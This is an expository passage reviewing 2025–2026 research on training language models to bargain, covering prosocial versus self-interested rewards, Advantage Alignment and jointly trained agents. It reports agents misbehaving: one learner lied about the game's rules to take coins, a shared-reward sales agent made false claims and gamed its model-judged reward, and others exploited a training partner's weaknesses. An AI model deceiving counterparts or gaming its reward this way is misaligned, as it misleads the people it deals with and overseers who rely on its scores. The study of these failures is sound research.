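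Newer models have less to gain in this way. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), a model with 2.3 billion parameters reached a deal in 93.9% of its negotiations as a seller before any training for reward. Training then slightly raised the value of each deal but lowered the deal rate to 90.9%, so the overall score stayed flat.

Although the experiment is good evidence that either reward can teach a weak model to follow the rules, it is weak evidence about how caring about the partner changes bargaining. Liao and colleagues note that λ can take any value between −1 and 1, but they tried only −1, 0 and 1, so this experiment also did not test giving the partner's points half weight.

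### What the reward did to honesty and vocabulary

The models also contradicted the facts less often after training. Liao and colleagues had GPT-4 flag messages that lied about an item's value, proposed an impossible split or went back on what the players had agreed. The share of flagged messages fell from 27% to 6% with the self-interested reward and from 24% to 4% with the prosocial one. Liao and colleagues contrast this with Facebook's claim that its agents learned to deceive, and conclude that sending mostly honest messages is a reasonable strategy even when the players' interests partly conflict.

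The measure doesn't fully support this conclusion. It counts lies together with accidental errors, and the untrained model made many of the latter, so lying could have become more common while the total fell. It might also miss feigned interest, since a player can ask for a worthless item without stating what it is worth. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training for profit made agents less honest when haggling over a single price, and their models already closed nearly every deal before training.

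Models trained on the self-interested reward had shorter dialogues from round to round and used fewer different words, while those trained on the prosocial reward had much longer dialogues, and their vocabulary held steady or grew. Liao and colleagues often saw prosocial models state their exact values, and suggest that these models gain by sharing everything they know. Self-interested models that argued for too long tended to lose track of the conversation and end with no deal, so the filter removed long arguments from the training data.

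Vocabulary size depends partly on length, because 500 long conversations contain more different words than 500 short ones. But the researchers also measured how predictable the word sequences were. Self-interested dialogues became more predictable, while prosocial ones stayed about the same. This drift was mild, since the messages became more uniform but were still ordinary English.

The prosocial result may depend on training. *CORE* (2025) found that models only told to cooperate, not trained to, used fewer different words as they settled on shared terms. In self-play, Llama 3.1-8B used 621 different words under neutral instructions, 457 when competing and 434 when cooperating, so competing reduced its vocabulary almost as much as cooperating did.

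### A convention that only a copy could follow

At λ = −1, average scores in self-play are always zero, so Liao and colleagues looked at deal rates and at 100 games per round against GPT-4. Deals became more common in self-play, but the model's results against GPT-4 didn't improve. The model failed to reach a deal in about 95% of preliminary games with people.

The transcripts show that the model had mistakenly learned to enter the items its partner should receive instead of its own. A low deal rate alone isn't a fault under this reward, because the model should refuse any losing deal.

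In the example pool, suppose the players agree that A takes both hats and B takes the rest. But A then enters the book and three balls, and B enters the two hats. The entries still add up to the pool, so the game counts as a deal, and each player receives what they had agreed to give the other. A person in B's place would enter the book and three balls, as agreed. A entered the same items, so both would score zero.

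The researchers attribute this to a shortage of useful examples. Few games at λ = −1 produced a positive reward, so the researchers relaxed the filter to include deals worth zero. A few games that had succeeded by mistake could then shape the next model. They conclude that self-play of this kind needs a starting model that already succeeds fairly often in the intended way.

### Repeated games and a partner that responds

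A self-interested agent may also have reason to care about its partner's points if the two will meet again. Cao and colleagues suspected that repetition would make cheap talk more credible, because an agent could punish a partner whose words didn't match its proposal. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites economics research going back to Sobel (1985) on how reputation and repeated dealings can make such talk more credible.

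Repetition lets agents reward and punish each other, but they still have to learn to do so. An ordinary learning agent treats its partner as part of the environment and learns only which of its own moves led to higher reward. Duque and colleagues proposed Advantage Alignment, a method that also takes the partner's response into account. It assumes that the partner favours the moves that bring it the most reward, so an agent can influence its partner by making some of the partner's moves more rewarding than others.

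The method works with advantages, which measure how much better a move turned out for a player than that player's average from the same position. Write A_t for the agent's own advantage in round t and B_t for its partner's. Ordinary training makes a move more likely in proportion to A_t. Advantage Alignment uses

A_t + β γ S_t B_t, with S_t = Σ γ^(t−k) A_k over earlier rounds k

Here γ gives less weight to rounds that are further apart, β sets the strength of the new term, and S_t sums up how well the agent has done so far.

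Suppose βγ is 1 and the agent gives up an item, losing 1 point of advantage while its partner gains 3. If the earlier rounds went well for the agent, with S_t = 2, the move gets a credit of −1 + 2 × 3 = 5 and becomes more likely. If they went badly, with S_t = −2, the credit is −7 and the move becomes less likely. The agent therefore learns to be generous only to partners who have treated it well. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learned strategy was close to tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move.

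Duque and colleagues tested the method on a repeated version of the item game in which there was nothing to hide and no way to talk. Both agents saw both sets of values. In each round they named, at the same moment, how much of each item they wanted, on a scale from 0 to 5. For an item worth v_A to agent A, the payoff was

r_A = v_A p_A / max(5, p_A + p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the two requests. If the requests are too large, the agents share the item in proportion to them, so every round pays something and "no deal" can't happen.

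With two items, one worth 5 to A and 1 to B and the other the reverse, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B asks only for its favourite | B asks for both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A asks only for its favourite | 5, 5 | 2.5, 5.5 |
| A asks for both | 5.5, 2.5 | 3, 3 |

Agents with ordinary self-interested training asked for everything and did poorly against each other. Prosocial agents never learned to retaliate against greedy partners. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other, and greedy partners couldn't exploit them. Training was unstable, and the researchers report results from each agent's best point in training instead of its final state.

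They made the values public to keep the comparison fair. Advantage Alignment needs the partner's advantages during training, and with private values, those advantages would have given it information that the ordinary agents lacked.

### Trust-and-Split: hidden values, revealed every round

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They used three games: the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split. Split No-Comm closely follows the item game above, with public values and no messages. In Trust-and-Split, players have private information and can talk freely.

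In each of ten rounds, two models divide ten coins. Each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the model with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each sends one message in free text, then both request a number of coins at the same time. The program reveals both hands and both requests before the next round starts.

Unlike players in "Deal or No Deal?", who know their own values, a player holding rock in this game doesn't know what a coin is worth even to itself until it learns whether its partner holds scissors or paper.

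If the models tell the truth and the one with the winning hand takes all ten coins, it scores 100 points and the other scores 0, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both demand everything, each gets five coins and averages 27.5 points. The table shows average points per round for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, after three kinds of training.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's score | Partner's score |
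| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-interested, ordinary training | itself | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Prosocial | itself | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Prosocial | self-interested | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | prosocial | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | self-interested | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Ordinary self-interested training made Qwen, Llama and Gemma models greedy in all the games. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands honestly and then demanded all the coins. This honesty is weak evidence of trust. If both players will ask for ten coins whatever they hear, lying and telling the truth earn the same reward, so training gave the models no incentive to change how they talked.

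Advantage Alignment averaged 41.6 over eight training runs, but in two of them the models ended up as greedy as the ordinary ones, so the other six must have averaged about 46. Some failed runs also produced malformed output. All three attempts with another model, Olmo3 7B, failed in a similar way, though the researchers hadn't adjusted the settings for it.

Piche and colleagues also trained ordinary self-interested models against fixed partners. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, running with little reasoning, the learner learned to misstate the rules. It would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and its partner accepted this. Against a fixed partner trained with Advantage Alignment, the same kind of learner found no way to gain by cheating and learned to cooperate.

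### Does repetition make talk credible?

The games with public values don't test this, because the agents had no private information and no way to send messages. Trust-and-Split tests part of it. Piche and colleagues didn't run the game without messages, but we can calculate how a silent pair would do. A player can't tell from its own hand alone which player should get the coins. If all the coins go to one player chosen blindly, the joint score averages 55, or 27.5 each, the same as for greedy pairs. The models that averaged about 46 each must have shared their hands and relied on each other's messages to divide the coins, although each was trained to maximize its own points.

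Repetition was necessary for this. In a single round, asking for all ten coins is always best, so two self-interested players have no use for each other's messages. Advantage Alignment wouldn't help, because without earlier rounds, S_t is zero and the method becomes ordinary training. Repetition alone wasn't enough, since models trained with the extra term switched off still averaged only 29.0, even though they played the same ten rounds and saw every past hand and request.

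This supports the 2018 conjecture, but in a game built to favour it. Trust-and-Split exposes any mismatch between what a player says and what it requests. It also reveals the hands, so a player learns after every round whether its partner lied about them. In a repeated version of Deal or No Deal, a player that pretended to want the hats might never be found out. The models also began with a shared language, while DeepMind's agents had to invent one. In the example of punishment that Piche and colleagues print, the model retaliates against a partner for requesting too many coins, not for lying.

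Advantage Alignment also has a practical limit. The model sees only its own hand when it plays, but the training program must know both players' rewards, which two rival companies would be unlikely to share. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial way around this. Agents were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning against a wide variety of partners, with no built-in assumptions about how those partners learn. They learned to work out during play what kind of partner they faced and adapt to it, which led to cooperation.

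## Training against a fixed partner or a learning one: language models in 2025 and 2026

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues at ByteDance used the standard item game to compare two ways of training language models. Some agents learned against a fixed partner, as Facebook's had in 2017, while others trained in pairs, with both sides learning at the same time. At the larger of two model sizes, the agents trained in pairs reached a deal in 92.7% to 98.4% of games with outside models not used in their training, but in only about 71% of games with copies of themselves.

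### Learning one partner's habits

A learner with one fixed partner can pick up tactics that work only on that partner, as Facebook's agent did when it learned to insist. Wang and colleagues call this the static-counterpart mismatch and measure it as

Δ = J_train − J_deploy

where J_train is the agent's average reward with its training partner and J_deploy is its average reward with the partners it meets later.

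Suppose the training partner gives in half the time, and the learner scores 8 points when it does and 4 when it doesn't. The learner averages 6 points. If later partners give in only 20% of the time, the learner averages 4.8, so the mismatch between partners lowers its average by 1.2 points.

The researchers also prove that

Δ = Cov(R, 1 − w)

where R is the reward from a conversation and w is how likely that conversation is with later partners, divided by how likely it was with the training partner. In the example, w is 0.4 for conversations in which the partner gives in (20% instead of 50%) and 1.6 for the rest. The mismatch is therefore positive when the agent earns its best scores in conversations that outsiders seldom have. The formula doesn't show that training against a fixed partner must lead to this. An agent could also learn sound general bargaining from a single partner, so the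 question needs an experiment.

### Two models that learn together

The ByteDance method, isolated bilateral reinforcement learning or IB-RL, puts a separate language model on each side. Both start from the same version of Qwen-3.5, with either 4 or 9 billion parameters, and they play each scenario four times. Each model's reward is its own points, with zero for no deal and a penalty for invalid moves. The training procedure then compares each reward with the same model's average over the group:

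credit = (R − μ) / σ

where μ is that average and σ the standard deviation.

In an example with the earlier pool of one book, two hats and three balls, A and B score 8 and 4 points in the first of four games, 6 and 10 in each of the next two, and 0 each in the last. A averages 5 points with a standard deviation of 3, so its credit for the first game is +1. B averages 6, and its credit for that game is −0.47. Training therefore makes A's messages in that game more likely and B's less likely. If both models had learned from the joint score instead, A's credit for the first game would have been only 0.15, because the next two deals had higher joint scores.

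The two models share no parameters, and each learns only from the words it wrote. But each model's partner keeps changing, which can make training unstable. To reduce this risk, Wang and colleagues sometimes had a model play an older version of its partner (30% of the time in the settings they report) and updated the two models at different rates. On a second task, in which one model phones another to sell cars, training without these precautions collapsed after about 25 rounds, and the seller began sending repetitive stock messages. The researchers removed both precautions at once, so the test can't show which one mattered.

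In their work on Advantage Alignment, Piche and colleagues tested the effect of older versions separately. In their item game with public values, agents averaged 111.4 points per round with older versions among their partners and 82.7 without them, about what greedy agents score. In Trust-and-Split, leaving out the older versions made no clear difference.

Facebook's researchers had frozen one agent to limit language drift. ByteDance's method instead penalises each model for moving far from its starting version. Wang and colleagues publish no measure of the agents' English. Outside models understood the agents well enough to close deals, but the format made this easier. Every concrete offer had to include a tagged line stating how many of each item the speaker would take, so an agent could write poor sentences and still make a clear offer.

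### Results with familiar and unfamiliar partners

For comparison, the researchers trained one agent against a fixed, untrained copy of Qwen and another against DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much stronger model. They tested all the agents on 1,000 of Facebook's test scenarios. The outside partners were DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, another strong model that none of the agents had trained with.

The table covers the 9-billion-parameter agents. Each entry gives the share of games that ended in a deal, the agent's own points per deal, and its average points per game, which is the product of the first two. Agents 0 and 1 are the jointly trained pair.

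| Agent | With its training partner | With a copy of itself | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained against Qwen | 89.7%, 7.6, 6.8 | 56.3%, 6.0, 3.4 | 79.4%, 3.6, 2.9 | 59.6%, 3.2, 1.9 |
| Trained against DeepSeek | 86.4%, 6.1, 5.3 | 46.2%, 6.6, 3.0 | 88.4%, 5.9, 5.2 | its training partner |
| Agent 0 | 97.4%, 5.6, 5.5 | 71.9%, 7.0, 5.0 | 94.8%, 5.9, 5.6 | 98.4%, 5.8, 5.7 |
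| Agent 1 | 97.4%, 8.1, 7.9 | 70.6%, 7.0, 4.9 | 92.9%, 6.7, 6.3 | 92.7%, 6.2, 5.7 |

The agent trained against Qwen clearly learned its partner's weaknesses. It scored 7.6 points per deal with Qwen but less than half that with either of the outside models, GLM and DeepSeek. Its average score per game fell from 6.8 points with Qwen to 2.9 with GLM and 1.9 with DeepSeek.

There is much weaker evidence that the agent trained with DeepSeek learned habits specific to its partner. It reached deals slightly more often with GLM, which it had not encountered in training, than with DeepSeek, and earned almost the same number of points. By the researchers' definition, it had almost no mismatch with GLM. The researchers instead cite its low deal rate with a copy of itself, 46.2%. But two agents that have both learned to hold out can deadlock even if neither has learned anything specific to DeepSeek.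 Training with a strong fixed partner may therefore avoid much of the problem, though one agent is weak evidence for that.

### More deals, or just more concessions?

An agent can raise its deal rate by accepting worse deals, but the jointly trained agents also averaged more points per game, so their extra deals didn't come from excessive concessions. With GLM, they averaged 5.6 and 6.3 points, compared with 5.2 for the better of the two agents trained with fixed partners. With DeepSeek, both jointly trained agents averaged 5.7, compared with 5.3 for the agent that had trained against DeepSeek.

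Agent 0 earned slightly less per deal with DeepSeek than the agent trained against DeepSeek (5.8 points against 6.1). It scored higher overall only because it reached a deal in 98.4% of its games, compared with 86.4% for the other agent. Agent 1 reached more deals and earned more per deal.

The differences in deal rate are statistically significant, but Wang and colleagues give no margins of error for points, and some of the gaps in points are under half a point. They also report only one jointly trained pair at each model size, so their tests account for chance in the choice of scenarios but not for variation between training runs.

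Joint training did little to improve the quality of the trades. The pair's deals with outside models reached between 83% and 87% of the highest possible joint score, while the agent trained against DeepSeek reached 85% with GLM and 87% with DeepSeek. GLM and DeepSeek, with no training on the game, reached 94% in their deals with each other, though they closed only 84.4% of their games. The trained agents' advantage was in closing deals, and part of it may come from learning the required format. Both sides had to confirm the same split in a set form, and the researchers counted output that was still malformed after two retries as no deal. The prompt also told every agent that a moderate score was better than no deal.

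### Conventions that only the pair shares

Agents 0 and 1 agreed with each other in 97.4% of games but with copies of themselves in only about 71%. Wang and colleagues attribute the 26-point gap to conventions that the two agents had developed together, but don't say what the conventions were. One possibility is that the agents divided roles. If agent 1 always names the final split and agent 0 always confirms it, two copies of agent 0 might each wait for the other to name one.

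Hard bargaining could explain part of the gap. When the two agents played each other, agent 1 scored 8.1 points per deal and agent 0 scored 5.6, although the rules favour neither side, so agent 1 was probably used to a partner that gave way. Two copies of agent 1 might well deadlock. But two copies of agent 0, the softer bargainer, failed almost as often, and private conventions explain that better.

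Even so, a low deal rate between copies is weak evidence of a private convention. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had not been trained on this game for the test, reached a deal with its own copy in only 75.3% of games. The jointly trained 4-billion-parameter models also showed the opposite pattern, reaching deals more often with copies of themselves (64.4% and 62.8% of games) than with each other (51.7%). Joint training still helped them reach deals with outsiders, at rates of 58.9% to 72.3%, compared with 40.6% to 56.7% for agents of the same size trained against fixed partners.

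Any habits the larger pair of agents developed with each other didn't stop them from adapting to GLM or DeepSeek. By contrast, the λ = −1 model in Liao and colleagues' experiments learned a way of entering splits that failed with almost every partner except its copy. The ByteDance study tested its agents only with other language models, so its results don't show how they would fare with people.

### A shared reward in a sales task

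Wang and colleagues also had both sides learn from one shared reward, but only on the car-sales task, where a sales agent phones a possible customer and tries to get permission to add them on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. For the final test, GPT-5.5 played 500 different customers, each of whom received three calls. The success rate is the share of customers who agreed in at least one call.

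| Training of the 9-billion-parameter sales agent | Success | Calls with false claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of real calls only | 62.8% | 2.5% |
| Separate rewards | 89.6% | 8.5% |
| Separate rewards, compared with a common average | 78.8% | 13.3% |
| Shared reward | 38.0% | 23.9% |

Training on the shared reward left the agent far worse than it was before reinforcement learning. According to the researchers, the two models settled into patterns that reinforced each other and raised the shared reward without making the agent better at selling.

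This result does not show how prosocial reward would work in the item game, because the two tasks compute reward differently. In the sales task, a language model assigned the rewards, and the customer was rewarded for behaving realistically, whether or not the customer benefited from the call. A pair could therefore raise its reward by producing conversations that the model rated highly. In the item game, a program adds up the points, so two prosocial agents can raise their joint score only by reaching more deals or better ones.

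A prosocial pair could still develop a code that nobody else understands, and a high joint score between the two wouldn't reveal it. The sales result is a good reason to test such pairs with outside partners, but it doesn't show how well they would do. The evidence from the item game is mixed. Prosocial training greatly raised GPT-3.5's scores with people, but its deals with them were less efficient than its deals with a copy of itself.

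The "common average" row has a similar limitation. In that version, each model kept its own reward, but the procedure compared both models' rewards with a single average. That distorts learning when the rewards have different scales, as they did in the sales task. In the item game, both players' scores run from 0 to 10, so the distortion would probably be smaller.

The researchers also trained the sales agent against three fixed partners. It succeeded with 64.2% of customers, compared with 78.8% and 84.6% for agents trained against only one. They suggest that what the agent learned from one partner interfered with what it learned from the others. Weis and colleagues found that a wide range of partners taught their agents to adapt, but the tasks differ so much that the two results don't contradict each other.

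### Learning from logged conversations

A learning partner has to be available throughout training, which is difficult if the partners are customers. In *Iterative Policy Optimization* (first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026), Jiang, Samanta and colleagues proposed a method that needs only records of past conversations. The agent holds a batch of negotiations, learns from the records, and then holds another batch.

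Learning takes two steps. First, a network learns to predict, from the conversation so far and a possible next message, how well the negotiation will end. For a deal after τ turns, the target for a message at turn t is

G_t = 0.9^(τ−t) · (points / 5)

A 5-point deal therefore counts as 1, and each further turn before the deal reduces the reward by 10%. In the second step, the agent writes several candidate messages at each point in the recorded conversations, and training makes it more likely to write those with high predicted rewards. This prediction replaces the simulated conversations that Facebook's 2017 agent relied on.

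Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on Deal or No Deal for four rounds of 400 conversations with a fixed, untrained copy of the same model. In scenarios not used in training, its average discounted reward rose from 0.52 to 0.70, while the best of six other training methods reached 0.60. In the training scenarios, the deal rate rose only from 81.2% to 87.3%, too little to explain the whole gain. The rest came from reaching deals faster and on better terms.

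One of the weaker methods fine-tuned the model on its own messages from every negotiation that ended in a deal. By the fourth round, the model's reward in new scenarios had fallen from 0.52 to 0.24. A similar method had worked for Liao and colleagues, but they kept only games with above-average rewards, and their model had reached few deals at the start. Once an agent reaches a deal in most negotiations, copying all the successful ones teaches it little about which deals are good.

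Claude Sonnet 4 compared 300 negotiations from before training with 300 from after it, matched by scenario. The share in which the agent revealed what items were worth to it fell from 71.3% to 57.0%. The agent more often used information from its partner (91.3%, up from 82.7%) and traded one type of item for another (80.3%, up from 72.3%). Training had not rewarded it for secrecy or for trading. The comparison didn't count requests for items that were worthless to the agent, so it doesn't show whether the agent learned to feign interest in them.

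In one printed example, the pool is three books, one hat and two balls. The trained agent valued each book and each ball at 2 and the hat at nothing, while its partner valued the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at nothing. Before training, the agent said that the hat was worthless to it and offered it in exchange for everything else. The two then became confused about whose share was whose and never reached a deal. After training, the agent let its partner speak first. The partner said it wanted the hat and at least one ball and could do without the books. The agent proposed that split, keeping the books and the other ball, and the partner accepted. Each scored 8, for a joint score of 16, the highest possible with these values.

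The trained agent could have earned 10 points, and left its partner 6, by pretending to want the hat and then "conceding" it for both balls, but it didn't try. It did gain from a partner that stated its minimum openly, and the prompt had told both sides to share which items they valued most. Jiang and colleagues tested the agent on new scenarios but always with the same partner model, so their results can't show whether it had learned to bargain or had learned that this partner answers honestly when asked. ByteDance's researchers set out to measure this problem.

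### Models that lose track of their own values

Jiang and colleagues also report that, without reminders, base models "drift from their assigned valuations" in long dialogues. Before each message, they inserted a line repeating the speaker's private values and the contents of the pool. They don't say how often the models drifted or how much the reminders improved the scores.

An agent that appears to feign interest in an item may have forgotten that the item is worthless to it. It might ask for hats, then give them up when its partner objects, and the transcript would look just like a deliberate feint. Researchers could test for this by comparing how often an agent asks for worthless items with and without the reminder of its values. If the requests mostly disappear with the reminder, forgetting was the likelier cause.

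### Scripted partners and self-play

*Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) trained Google's Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, against fixed programs in a three-item game with private values and no free talk. Imitating expert strategies raised the model's average payoff with cooperative programs from 6.04 to 7.05, but it also taught the model to give way on every item. Aggressive programs' advantage over it rose from 0.06 to 6.03. Reinforcement learning then cut this advantage to 0.14 and raised the payoff to 10.93.

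Arumugam and colleagues attribute the improvement to a penalty for being exploited. Their algorithm as published would cancel this penalty out, because it subtracts the same penalty from every game in a group and then subtracts the group's average. Elsewhere they say they calculated the penalty separately for each game, which would avoid the problem. They didn't train a version on points alone, so ordinary reward training may explain the improvement.

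A learning partner doesn't guarantee progress either. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both sides of a game in which players trade five kinds of resource with private values. The player whose holdings are worth more at the end wins, so a trade that helps both sides affects the result only if it changes who is ahead. In ordinary self-play, the model's rewards rose while its win rate against a fixed outside model, Gemini 2.0, fell.

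The cause was the training method, which gives credit for doing better than average. When nearly every game ends the same way, nearly every result is close to average, so learning stops. The researchers detected when this happened, then gave extra credit to rare outcomes and less to the usual one. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the average win rate against three outside models to 32.4%, compared with 20.7% for the best of the other training methods.
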